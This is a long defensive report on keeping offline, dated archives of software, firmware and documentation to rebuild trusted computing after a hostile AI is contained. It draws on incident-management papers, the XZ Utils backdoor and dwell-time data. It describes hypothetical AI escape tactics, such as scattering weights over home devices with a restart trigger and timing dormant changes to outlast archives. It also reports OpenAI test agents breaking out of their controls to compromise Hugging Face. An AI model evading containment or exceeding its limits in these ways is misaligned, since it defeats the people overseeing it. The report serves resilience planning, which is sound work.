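# Offline archives of trusted software and hardware for rebuilding computing after an attack by a hostile AI

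## Why a rebuild would need copies made in advance

A recovery seed is a stored set of software, documents and machines from which people could rebuild trusted computing without using anything that may have been compromised. It is meant for one situation, in which a hostile AI has spread through the world's computers and people have stopped it, or at least cut it off from the networks and power it needs. Most of the computers may still be sound, but nobody can tell which, because any machine the AI could reach may hold a hidden change to its software or a dormant copy of the AI.

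The usual way to fix an infected computer is to erase it and reinstall everything. This requires clean sources outside the computer, such as a download server, a software company, or a second computer on which to prepare the installation disc. After an attack this broad, all of these could be compromised, and so could any program for finding hidden changes, since it would also have come from such a source. A rebuild would therefore need copies of the software that were made before the AI could alter it and have been kept out of the AI's reach ever since.

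Few people have written about archives for this purpose. Companies prepare for ransomware (criminal software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), engineers prepare for fires and failed disks, and libraries preserve old software as part of culture. Some of their methods apply here, but we can only infer how well they would work against a hostile AI, because nobody has yet had to recover from an AI attack on this scale.

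### What has to be copied, and how people check a copy

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. A compiler, itself a program, translates source code into a compiled program, which consists of the machine instructions that the computer runs. Experts need time and special tools to work out what a compiled program does, so a malicious change is harder to find there than in source code. Firmware is software stored in hardware components such as the main circuit board, a disk drive or a network card. It starts before other software and usually remains after the owner wipes the disk.

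A backup is a copy of data that its owner keeps in case the original is lost. Most backups run on a schedule and copy whatever is on the machine that day, including anything an intruder has put there.

People mostly check copies with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single letter of the file gives a different hash. Someone who writes down a file's hash today can compute it again in twenty years to see whether the file is still the same. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file.

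### Stopping an AI does not clean the machines

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Most writing on this risk is about preventing it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the same definition but covers what people should do afterwards, which is first containment, then threat neutralization, then recovery.

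Containment means stopping the incident by disrupting what the AI needs to run and spread: datacentres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. In the mildest class of incident, disrupting a single datacentre is enough. In the middle class, authorities shut down computing clusters and parts of the network. In the worst, they shut down power and production widely and accept catastrophic harm because they judge the alternative to be worse. Containment can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as it can no longer act freely.

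Threat neutralization means eliminating the AI while containment still holds. Gruetzemacher argues that the order matters because lifting containment while the AI survives would put everyone back where they were before containment began. In one hypothetical case, before anyone catches it, an AI splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and scatters the pieces over many consumer devices. It also leaves a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments are reported to be relaxing their measures. The restarted AI also knows how its first attempt failed. Gruetzemacher admits that a model spread over home devices might run impossibly slowly, and the AI would first need access to all those devices. Still, the monitoring program could be small and ordinary, and a search for AI models would miss it.

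Existing security tools might also miss a hostile AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warns that containment may fail if an AI has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Powerful systems run across many computers, so switching off a single machine would not stop them. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Gruetzemacher also considers a proposal from Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, to send a second AI to hunt down the first. The second AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as the first, so people would be relying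 on another powerful AI, on machines they cannot trust.

The two surer methods left are to keep containment in place indefinitely or to replace the network and computing infrastructure outright. Gruetzemacher judges that replacement would give "nearly complete confidence" that the threat was gone, but doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

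The doubt concerns cost and will, but the framework also does not say where trusted replacements would come from, a question that has to be answered first. A new router would not be a trusted replacement if the AI could reach the factory's control systems or the computer on which the manufacturer built the firmware. Gruetzemacher counts factories among the things a hostile AI would depend on, so they are among the first places to suspect. Unless some production line had stayed out of the AI's reach throughout, people would have to start from equipment and software that somebody had set aside earlier.

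Security researchers have reached a similar conclusion on a much smaller scale. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines latent compromise (a malicious change that nobody has discovered) in AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves. Replacing the model does not end such an incident, because the change may be in the agent's stored memories, plugins, start-up instructions or configuration files. The paper recommends cutting off credentials and outside connections, recording hashes of all these parts, and then rebuilding every changeable part from a known-good, independently protected source. Defenders should restore network access only in stages, after tests. They should also expect the attack to target the backups, and should keep at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration.

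The advice looks sound for one organisation whose suppliers are unaffected, since it can go back to them if its own copies turn out to be bad. After a worldwide attack, the offline copy would also have to replace what the suppliers normally provide, which is far more than the paper's advice was meant to cover.

### What officials asked for when they played it through

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs in 2025 of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise about a crisis of this kind. People who might have to handle such a crisis played the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. In the opening turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, investigators trace it to AI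 agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

Fifty people took part across the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In every run the players thought the agents had probably compromised critical infrastructure, perhaps past easy recovery. They wanted backups that the country could use to reset systems such as finance, food supply and health care. Players in one run also asked for a secure and trusted means of communication, because much of the world's telecommunications would be unreliable just when the government had to coordinate with companies and foreign partners. Many participants said that the United States lacked both the plans and the tools to identify compromised systems and shut them down.

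This is thin evidence about what would work. The scenario stipulated that the agents had spread everywhere, and participants expressed a wish for backups in a two-hour discussion but did not design them. Smith and colleagues give the backups one short paragraph and do not say what they would contain, who would keep them, or how anyone would know that the agents had not got into them first. But quite different groups asked for clean backups in all four runs, and all of them seem to have assumed that such backups could exist.

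### Unchanged and clean

An archive can show that a copy has not changed since its capture date, the day it was made, but not that the copy was clean on that day.

Suppose an intruder alters an operating system in January. On 1 March an archivist copies the system to a disc, computes its hash, writes the hash on paper and locks the disc in a vault. Twenty years later another archivist computes the hash again and finds that it matches. The disc still holds exactly what it held on 1 March, including the intruder's change, and anyone who installs from it will install that change on every machine.

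A valid digital signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the program was intact before then. If an intruder has altered the computer on which a software company builds its programs, the company will unknowingly sign the altered program, and the signature will be valid.

"Known-good" therefore has to mean that people believe, on stated evidence, that a copy was free of malicious changes when they captured it and that it has not changed since. These two beliefs need different kinds of evidence. Hashes, locked rooms, storage that blocks deletion and storage with no network connection help establish only the second. Checking hashes works only if the list of hashes is as well protected as the files, because an intruder who can rewrite both can make them match, and only if the computer doing the comparison has not been compromised.

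Evidence that a copy is clean has to come from knowing who had access to the software before it was copied, inspecting the source code, and having independent parties build the same program and compare results. The copy's date also matters a good deal, because intruders often go unnoticed for some time, and a copy made a week before an attack was discovered may already be compromised.

Most existing practice is much better at ensuring that a copy hasn't changed since it was made than at ensuring that it was clean to begin with. That is often enough for ransomware, since the victim usually learns of the attack when the files lock up and can then look for an older copy. But a hostile AI that meant to outlast its defeat would have good reason to leave changes that stay hidden.

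### The cases in which a seed would matter

Recovering from many attacks would not require an offline archive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recovered by conventional means. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the flaw through which the agents had entered, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected passwords and keys. It also checked the software it builds and publishes, and found it clean. The company could rebuild because it still had trusted software and the help of outside specialists whose own computers were uncompromised.

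A seed is useless if an AI wins permanently, whether it kills everyone or leaves survivors who aren't free to open a vault and start work. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss of control by how much harm it does and how hard it is to interrupt. The mildest degree, Deviation, causes harm too small to count as a national-level event, and the worst, Strict loss of control, means human extinction. A seed could help in the degree between, called Bounded, where the damage is great and containment is difficult but not impossible. Even some Bounded incidents would not call for a seed. If automated systems fell into a runaway interaction that no one intended, disconnecting them from each other might be enough, and there would be little reason to suspect hidden copies. A seed is needed after an attack by an adversary, when people have regained control of the buildings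 and the power switches but cannot trust what is inside the machines.

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely an attack by a hostile AI is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records wide disagreement among experts, some of whom consider loss of control implausible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence and not an estimate of probability. It found two studies on autonomous replication, the ability most relevant to dormant copies of an AI. They pointed in opposite directions, and the paper called the evidence speculative.

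Both assessments are now dated. Uuk and colleagues cover systems only up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require, but by July OpenAI's agents were working their way through two companies' systems over a period of days. The report's advice on preparation is less dated. It warns that managing a loss of control could take substantial work in advance, even while the likelihood and timing remain unclear. An archive is an extreme case because its copies have to be made before the attack.

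### The objection that recovery is hopeless

Many people who take hostile AI seriously would call an archive of old software wasted effort. They would argue that an AI able to overrun the world's computers could also survive on a handful of them. Governments would need weeks or months to shut things down properly, and by then the AI would have hidden. It could wait, then deceive someone, break into something, or find a method that no one has thought of. Meanwhile, the people facing it would have switched off every other AI that might have helped them. Gruetzemacher thinks that assumptions like these are why so few researchers have studied how to manage such an incident.

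A scenario may be "impossible" partly because of how people have built the world, which they can change. Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" to mean preparations that move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly". Defenders don't need to outwit a superior intelligence if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. Robots could carry hardware that stops them unless people periodically renew a cryptographic permission. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no software can override. Such measures would leave an AI with only attacks that might fail, such as persuading people to help it.

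A seed would fit that description, though Gruetzemacher does not propose one. No program can rewrite a disc kept offline in a locked room. An AI would need people's help to tamper with the disc after the copy was made, and it would be less likely to succeed the more separate people it had to win over. A seed may also help indirectly. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they expect society to survive it, and a tested way to restart the computers would give them one reason to expect that.

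Gruetzemacher concedes some of the reply's limits. The examples assume that systems which are secure today would also withstand a superintelligent attacker, and it is unclear what organisation could carry out a programme of this size. If an AI can already act on the world without relying on any machine that people could switch off, the objection holds and no archive will help.

But an AI hiding on a few computers has lost the datacentres, networks and factories that made it dangerous. It would most likely get them back if people had nothing else to use, and so turned the old machines on again and reconnected them. A seed would let people build new machines instead, but they would have to keep these separate from the old ones, because a single careless connection could undo the work.

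## Choosing how old the archived copies should be

An older copy is less likely to contain a hostile AI's work, because the AI had less time, or none, to reach the software before someone copied it. But people keep finding flaws in old software, and an old operating system may not run on a newer computer because it lacks the right drivers (small programs that operate a particular piece of hardware). A copy from 2015 almost certainly contains none of a hostile AI's work, but it has eleven years of published flaws and probably cannot use a network card designed in 2024.

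How old the archived copies should be depends partly on how long an intruder can go unnoticed in a system. Security companies measure this time for human intruders.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, spent investigating break-ins in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs to get inside a company. The overall median is so low partly because in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first heard of the break-in from the attackers.

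Some spies stay far longer, as in the campaign that *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes. Suspected Chinese groups installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM (a hidden way into a system that bypasses the normal login) on network equipment and other machines that cannot run ordinary security software. They went undetected for 393 days on average. In many cases the victims' logs did not go back that far, so investigators could not tell how the intruders had got in. According to CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware*, the attacks go back at least three years and have affected dozens of organisations.

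These figures probably understate the problem, because they include only intrusions that somebody found. They also cover data theft from particular organisations, so the odds of discovering a change hidden in software that millions of people install may be quite different.

### What this would mean for a copy's age

Suppose dwell times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 393 days. This assumes that defenders have the same chance of catching an intruder each day, however long it has been inside. A copy that is t days old when they discover the attack predates the intrusion if the dwell time was shorter than t, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−t/393).

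This gives about 60.5% for a one-year-old copy, about 94% for a three-year-old copy, and 99% for a five-year-old copy. Most of the benefit comes in the first three years. After that, each extra year adds little safety while the software keeps aging.

The exponential curve is convenient but fits the wider data badly. If all of Mandiant's cases followed such a curve with a median of 14 days, only about one intrusion in 70 million would last more than a year, yet Mandiant reports several that did. Some of the intruders want quick money and others want to stay, and an archivist should plan for the second group.

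A worse problem is that the calculation assumes the intruder can't control when it is discovered, whereas a strategic AI could choose when to reveal itself. If it knew that the oldest copy in the archive was three years old, it could plant its changes and stay hidden for just over three years. The probability that the copy was clean would then be zero instead of 94%. A ten-year-old copy would fail in the same way against an AI that could wait ten years.

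Some malware is already designed to stay dormant, though for shorter periods. Yoder and colleagues recovered a BRICKSTORM sample with a timer that kept it from contacting its operators until a date months away. The intruders installed it after the victim began investigating them. Any backup made in those months would have contained the sample, and nobody watching the network would have seen it do anything.

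Waiting does carry risks for the AI, because defenders may find its changes. If they found them at the same rate as they find BRICKSTORM, each change would have only a 6% chance of staying hidden for three years. If the AI planted 50 independent changes, the chance that at least one survived would be about 96%, but defenders would have found about 47 of the others by then and would almost certainly know about the attack. A long wait therefore makes sense only for an AI that hides its work much better than the spies who use BRICKSTORM. That is possible, since a dormant change sends no data and gives defenders little to notice.

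To avoid guessing how patient the AI might be, people need a copy that was taken offline before any AI could have carried out such an attack. This section first describes a patient attack that people have already carried out, then discusses how old such a copy must be.

### XZ Utils, a backdoor two years in preparation

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the later attack on it from public emails and records of changes to the code.

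On 29 October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and many useful ones followed. In the spring of 2022 other accounts began to complain that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over. The people behind these accounts seem to have existed nowhere else on the internet, and were probably invented to put pressure on Collin. The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 they published a release of their own.

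The attack came in February 2024, when Jia Tan hid malicious code in the project's test files, where nobody expected readable source code. They then published version 5.6.0 with an altered build script that put the hidden code into the finished program. On affected Linux systems, the attacker could run any command remotely without logging in. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reported that the altered script was only in the release files, so a copy of the project's source repository would have lacked the part that activated the backdoor.

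Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor on 28 March 2024 after noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power. The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent. By then the backdoor had reached the test versions of several Linux systems.

The dwell time was under five weeks when measured from the release of the malicious code, which is not unusual. But the attacker had been in the project for 29 months, so everyone who wanted to go back to an older version had to decide whether it should predate the malicious release or the attacker's arrival.

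Debian, one of the largest Linux projects, went back to version 5.4.5 on the day of the discovery. A developer called this an emergency measure in Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*. The developers did not know everything the backdoor did, or whether the attacker had slipped in other changes earlier. They discussed following Gentoo, another Linux project, to version 5.4.2, the first that Jia Tan released. They also considered 5.4.1, Collin's last release, though Jia Tan could already change the code by then. On the mailing list of Cygwin, a project that brings Linux tools to Windows, Thompson (2024) quoted a participant who mentioned talk of going back to about 5.3.1.

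Collin settled most of this by going through Jia Tan's changes one at a time. In his review, hosted on the project's website, Tukaani, he found most of the changes acceptable and dated the first preparation for the backdoor to January 2024. So Debian's emergency choice had been a good one. But the first full version of the review came out only on 29 May, two months after the discovery, even though Collin knew the code better than anyone. Even then, not every change could be classed simply as clean or not. One from June 2023 looked like an ordinary speed improvement, and may have been one, but the backdoor later relied on it.

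There was also some doubt about where to get an old version. On the day of the disclosure, Liguori (2024) warned a security mailing list not to trust even the older releases on the project's website, since the attacker might have altered them. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), later explained that Jia Tan had never had access to the main site. The warning was still reasonable at the time, and it is important for an archive. A 2021 version downloaded in 2026 has spent five years on a connected server where an intruder could have replaced it. It counts as a 2021 copy only if somebody took it offline in 2021, or recorded its hash then and kept the record safe.

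### Thousands of components

XZ Utils is one of many components in a working system, and a hidden change in any of them might be enough to compromise the whole system. If a seed has 2,000 components, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a hidden compromise, the probability that all of them are clean is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%. On average, two components would be compromised, and nobody would know which ones.

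The 0.1% is made up, and no one has good data for estimating it. But the calculation shows that being 99.9% sure of each component gives little assurance about the whole seed. Choosing older copies helps somewhat. If greater age halved the risk for each component, the chance of a fully clean seed would rise to about 37%. Cutting the number of components to 100, without changing their age, would raise that chance to about 90%. A small seed of fairly recent software may therefore be safer than a large seed of old software.

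The components would not be independent, either. One compromised compiler could put a hidden change into everything it compiled, and most of the seed would then be bad at once. Some compromises would also be more useful to an attacker than others. The XZ backdoor worked only on systems where the remote login program loaded the compression library, and on some Linux systems it never did.

### Software from before AI

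Physicists have a similar problem with steel. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 the air contained radioactive fallout, some of which ended up in the metal. For sensitive radiation detectors, people salvaged older steel, known as low-background steel, from sunken ships. The programmer John Graham-Cumming borrowed the name for lowbackgroundsteel.ai, a list of material from before AI-generated content filled the web. A June 2025 column in SaskToday mentions entries including a full copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and GitHub's Arctic Code Vault. Evans's *If you don't make it beautiful, it's for sure doomed* dates the vault's snapshot to 2 February 2020.

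The comparison holds in one important respect, because no AI can have altered a disc that people locked away before the AI existed, just as nobody can contaminate a ship that was already on the seabed in 1919. The date is therefore evidence that the AI did not alter the disc, however clever the AI turns out to be.

But Graham-Cumming's list is meant to preserve human writing, so anything an AI wrote counts as contamination. A recovery seed needs to be free of malicious code, which people were writing long before AI could. Unlike steel from 1919, which contains no fallout, software from 2019 may well contain a backdoor that an intelligence service put there. A hostile AI that found such a backdoor could use it just as well as one of its own.

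The comparison also fails in two practical ways. A physicist can measure the radioactivity of a piece of steel, but no instrument can measure how malicious a program is. Also, fallout has faded since most atmospheric nuclear tests ended, so new steel is now good enough for most uses, whereas old software becomes riskier to use as people find more flaws in it.

Even so, a cut-off at the end of 2021 has some appeal, because hardly any AI-written code existed then and no AI could have run a campaign like Jia Tan's. But the seed would lack every improvement and driver released since. AI models now write much of the world's new code, so anyone who refuses all AI-written code will also have to refuse most future software, and more of it each year.

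That would give up a lot to avoid something that is mostly harmless. A model that writes a working function at a programmer's request has not attacked anybody, and its mistakes are usually ordinary ones. Apparent human authorship would not prove much either, since a hostile AI could submit code under a false name. Collin worked with Jia Tan for over two years without finding out who was behind the name.

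An AI that wrote code had an opportunity to sabotage it. If one model wrote parts of thousands of projects and was hostile or had been tampered with, it could have put related weaknesses into all of them, which no human contributor could do. Models also produce code faster than people can read it, so more of it probably goes into use without careful review. Archivists therefore have good reason to record which code an AI wrote and to inspect it more closely, but AI authorship does not show that any particular piece is malicious.

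A better basis for the cut-off is what AI systems could do on the capture date. The models of 2023 could write code on request, but without a person directing them they could not have spent two years gaining a volunteer's trust and hiding a backdoor. A copy from the end of 2023 is therefore nearly as safe from AI tampering as one from 2021, and much more useful. The same argument is far weaker for a copy from 2026, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems that July. The right cut-off between these dates is hard to determine, partly because developers may have had more capable models than the public knew about.

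### Old copies and newly found flaws

XZ Utils also shows the drawback of archiving older versions, which can contain flaws that are discovered only later. Someone who distrusted everything Jia Tan had released would naturally have chosen version 5.4.1. In 2025 Harri Koskinen discovered a flaw in how XZ unpacks files, which could crash the program or perhaps let an attacker run code, and Debian's *DSA-5895-1* announced a fix for 5.4.1. The even older version 5.2.5 was in Debian before Jia Tan first wrote to the project, but Debian's *DLA-4690-1* records that it also needed a fix, for another flaw catalogued in 2026. Debian's *Information on source package xz-utils* lists six security announcements for this one small component.

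AI is speeding up the search for software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. An archivist could not have avoided it by choosing a copy from 2021, or even 2001. A hostile AI could presumably find such flaws too, including unpublished ones.

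New copies have this problem too. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before the fix comes out. The newest version of a program has fewer published flaws, but attackers may already be using flaws that its makers do not know about.

For a seed, though, an accidental flaw is usually less dangerous than a change hidden by an attacker. Most flaws do harm only when an attacker can send something to the machine. The flaw in XZ needs a specially made compressed file, and a computer with no network connection that opens only files from the archive will never receive one. A malicious compiler would still work on that computer, and could alter every program that people built there. This is a reason to choose old copies of the compiler and other basic tools, which can run offline, and newer copies of software that has to connect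 to a network.

An archivist could also store later fixes separately, next to the old version. A fix is often only a few lines long, so a programmer can read it far more easily than a whole new release. But somebody would have to read each fix, because an attacker can publish a false one. In March 2024, when Red Hat's tests began to show errors caused by the backdoor, Jia Tan published a false fix as a distraction and quietly replaced the malicious files the next day.

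### A ladder of dated copies

No single capture date is right for both the compiler and the network software, and nobody can know when an attack will begin. An archive should therefore hold a series of copies from different dates and never overwrite any of them. Ordinary backup schemes delete older copies to save space, so a hostile AI could defeat them by waiting until the last clean copy was deleted.

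With yearly copies, the XZ attack would have been fairly easy to undo. A copy from 1 January 2024 would have predated any preparation Collin found for the backdoor. Anyone who distrusted all of Jia Tan's work could have used the copy from 1 January 2022, made five weeks before Collin accepted any of it, but that copy would have lacked two more years of updates.

The spacing determines how much people lose by going back. If an intrusion begins at a random moment between two copies, the newest clean copy will on average be half an interval older than the intrusion. That is six months for yearly copies and about six weeks for quarterly ones. Closer spacing makes inspection easier as well, because people can compare two neighbouring copies and look only at what changed. It makes sense to take copies more often while AI systems are improving quickly. For an archive that started in December 2026,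 the ladder might look like this:

| Capture date | Copies | Main use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 or earlier | At least one | Compilers and basic tools, from before AI could have tampered with them | Needs computers of about the same age |
| 2022 to 2025 | One a year | Complete systems from before AI could act alone for long | The later years are less certain |
| December 2026 | One | Current software and drivers | An AI may already have altered it |
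| 2027 onwards | One every three months | Later fixes and support for new hardware | The risk grows as AI improves |

The earlier copies would have to come from discs and archives that people took offline at the time, and some years may be missing or incomplete.

Copies that turn out to be compromised are still worth keeping. Yoder and colleagues report that in several BRICKSTORM cases, someone had removed the malware from the victim's machines, but investigators found it in old backup images. After an attack by an AI, people could start a computer from the oldest copy that still ran and use it to compare the later ones. The date of the first copy containing a suspicious file would be the latest possible date for the intrusion, and they could then decide how much of the newer software to risk using.

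## Deciding what has to be in the archive

Each dated copy on the ladder has to be complete, because people rebuilding from it would have nowhere safe to download a missing file. What counts as complete depends on what they want to run first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), a guide for companies that run power, water and similar services, begins with the services that people need to survive. An operator works out the minimum equipment and software needed to deliver them, perhaps with staff doing some work by hand, and keeps tested offline copies of what that minimum requires.

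Gruetzemacher would give priority after a loss of control to government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. All of these need electricity, and power grids need computers, so the software that controls power stations should be among the first things in the archive.

### An inventory by layer

The closest thing to an official list is the *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026) from NIST, the American standards agency. OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run machinery such as pumps and turbines. The guide is meant for a single organisation and does not mention compilers, which people would also need after a worldwide attack.

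| Layer | What to store | Why people would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The source, the record of past changes and the official release files | To inspect programs, fix flaws and adapt them to other hardware |
| Build tools | Compilers and the programs that control a build | To turn source code into programs |
| Ready-to-run programs | Compiled programs for each common type of processor | To start work before anyone has built anything |
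| Installation images | Discs that start a blank computer, and golden images of complete systems | To install the first machines |
| Drivers | Drivers for disks, network cards and screens of several ages | To use whatever hardware has survived |
| Firmware and microcode | Files for circuit boards, disks, network cards and processors | To replace firmware that an AI may have altered |
| Configurations | Network settings and the control programs of industrial equipment | To make general software run a particular network or plant |
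| Data formats | Written descriptions of file formats, and programs that open them | To read existing records |
| Manuals | Guides to all the software and equipment | To replace the websites where experts look things up |
| Circuit and board documentation | Circuit diagrams and chip data sheets | To repair boards and load firmware directly into a chip |
| Reading software | Programs that read, unpack and check the archive | To get at everything else |

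Software Heritage and the Arctic Code Vault hold mostly source code. An archive of source code alone would be no use on the first day, because people would need a compiler to turn it into programs they could run, and a compiler is itself a compiled program. If the archive held only compiled programs, people could run them at once but would struggle to inspect them or fix flaws discovered since they were archived.

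The record of past changes is worth storing because Lasse Collin used it to check Jia Tan's work on XZ Utils one change at a time. The release files are also needed because the script that activated the backdoor appeared only in them. With both, a programmer can look for anything in the release that is missing from the record.

Manufacturers seldom publish the source code of their firmware. Microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, is even harder to inspect because manufacturers usually encrypt updates to it. Archivists would have to store these files as they are and rely mainly on their age as a reason to trust them.

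Industrial plants use programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged computers, to open valves and start motors. To reload one, an engineer may need its control program, the manufacturer's configuration software, a licence key for that software and a special cable. NIST tells operators to keep all four. No central archive could keep up with the settings of every waterworks, so operators would have to keep their own copies and update them after each change. These files can also contain passwords and reveal a plant's vulnerabilities, which is another reason not to collect them in one place.

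The archive also needs the software that reads it, which is easy to forget. Debian compresses most of its packages (programs bundled with their installation instructions) in the XZ format, so people need an XZ unpacker to open them. If the only copy of the unpacker is inside one of those packages, people can't get it out. Jia Tan compromised the XZ software, so the unpacker needs especially careful checking. live-bootstrap, a project for building an operating system from very few ready-made parts, deals with this by building simple unpacking and hash-checking programs near the start.

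### What one small server needs

Suppose people want a Linux server to store files and provide name lookup for one office. Name lookup turns a name such as "printer" into the numerical address computers use to reach each other. Two free programs can do this work, BIND for the names and Samba for the files. Their dependency closure, which is everything needed to build and run them, including whatever their dependencies need in turn, contains far more than these two programs.

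To run, BIND needs OpenSSL for encryption, libuv for network connections, and several smaller libraries (collections of code that programs share). Samba needs others, including a second encryption library, GnuTLS. Nearly all of these need the C library, which most Linux programs use.

To boot, the server needs working firmware on its main board, a boot loader (a small program that loads the operating system), the Linux kernel, and drivers for its disk and network card. Many network cards also need a firmware file from the manufacturer every time they start. Debian keeps these files apart from its main collection because they are not free software. Someone who copied only the main collection might get a server that starts normally but cannot use its network card.

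Building the two programs requires a C compiler and Perl, and Samba also requires Python. Each of these has its own source code and dependencies. GCC, the usual compiler, has to be built with an existing C++ compiler, which on most Linux systems is an earlier copy of GCC. Because of this circular dependency, the archive must include at least one compiler in ready-to-run form.

The server also has to work without the internet. It needs a file listing the names and network addresses of the office's computers, and the other computers need some way to get their addresses. Its clock must also be right, because computers reject security certificates that seem to have expired. Some of Debian's package lists expire too, and the installation program then rejects them unless someone changes a setting. A person who did not know about that setting could be unable to install from even a perfect archive.

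Some Linux systems track dependencies automatically. Nix has recipes for more than 80,000 packages, each specifying the exact software needed to build the package (*Lila*, 2026). *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) tested whether old recipes still work by rebuilding 709,816 packages from 17 versions of the Nix collection, dated 2017 to 2023. About 99.8% could still be built. The paper did not test conventional systems such as Debian, but notes that recreating their exact build conditions from years ago is much harder. This is a good argument for storing recipes like Nix's, but they would work on a disconnected machine only if the archive also held every file they call for.

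### Building with the network unplugged

The most reliable way to find missing items is to try the build without a network. Testers erase a computer, remove its network cable and wireless card, install a system using only the archive, and start building. Something will probably fail before long. Samba's build, for example, stops if a Perl module called Parse::Yapp is missing. The testers add the module to the archive, then erase the computer before each new attempt because leftover files could hide another missing item.

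Some builds fail offline because they try to download components. Programs in newer languages such as Rust and JavaScript often fetch hundreds of them. Debian forbids such downloads when building packages in its main collection, so Debian is a convenient place to start.

Other gaps cause no error, because many build scripts leave out a feature if they can't find the library for it. Samba might build successfully but be unable to share a printer. Testers therefore have to use the finished server as well as build it. They would install it on a second blank machine, look up a name from a third machine, save a file and read it back. Setting all the clocks forward ten years would show which certificates and package lists expire.

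Disconnecting everything at once is also important. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with agencies from other countries, warns that isolating only some systems may leave dependencies undiscovered. It notes that industrial systems often rely on other networks for user accounts, name lookup, address assignment, certificates and the time. If testers unplug the file server but leave the office's clock server online, for instance, they won't notice that the clock server gets its time from the internet.

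### How much space it takes

Debian's *mirror_size*, a table that comes with a program for copying the Debian collection, lists sizes as of 30 June 2025. For Debian 13, the source code took up about 114 GB, the compiled packages for ordinary PCs 52 GB, and the packages that work on any processor 74 GB. That makes 240 GB for one release on one type of machine. All the releases and processor types in the table came to about 1.7 TB.

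Debian's *Mirror Size* page gives a much larger total of 5,569 GB. This may be too high, since a user on a Debian mailing list reported in 2022 that a partial copy took only about 63% of the listed size, but it is still the safer figure for planning.

IBM sells LTO-10 backup tape cartridges that hold up to 40 TB each. The table below compares them with 100 GB optical discs.

| What people store | Size | 100 GB discs | 40 TB tapes |
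|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 for PCs, with source | 240 GB | 3 | Under 1% of one |
| All releases and processor types, June 2025 | 1.7 TB | 17 | About 4% of one |
| The whole collection, by the website's count | 5.6 TB | 56 | About 14% of one |
| Ten dated copies of the whole collection | 56 TB | 557 | 2 |

Ten copies would cover the ladder from 2021 to the end of 2027 if Debian stayed the same size, though it keeps growing. Firmware, manuals and commercial software would take more space, but no free software needs to be left out for lack of space.

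A compromised package does harm only if someone installs it, so a bigger archive is not in itself less safe. If the office server ran 300 packages and each had a 0.1% chance of being compromised (a made-up figure), there would be a 74% chance that all 300 were clean, however many other packages were in the vault. It therefore makes sense to keep a large archive and install only a small part of it.

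### Software that depends on its maker

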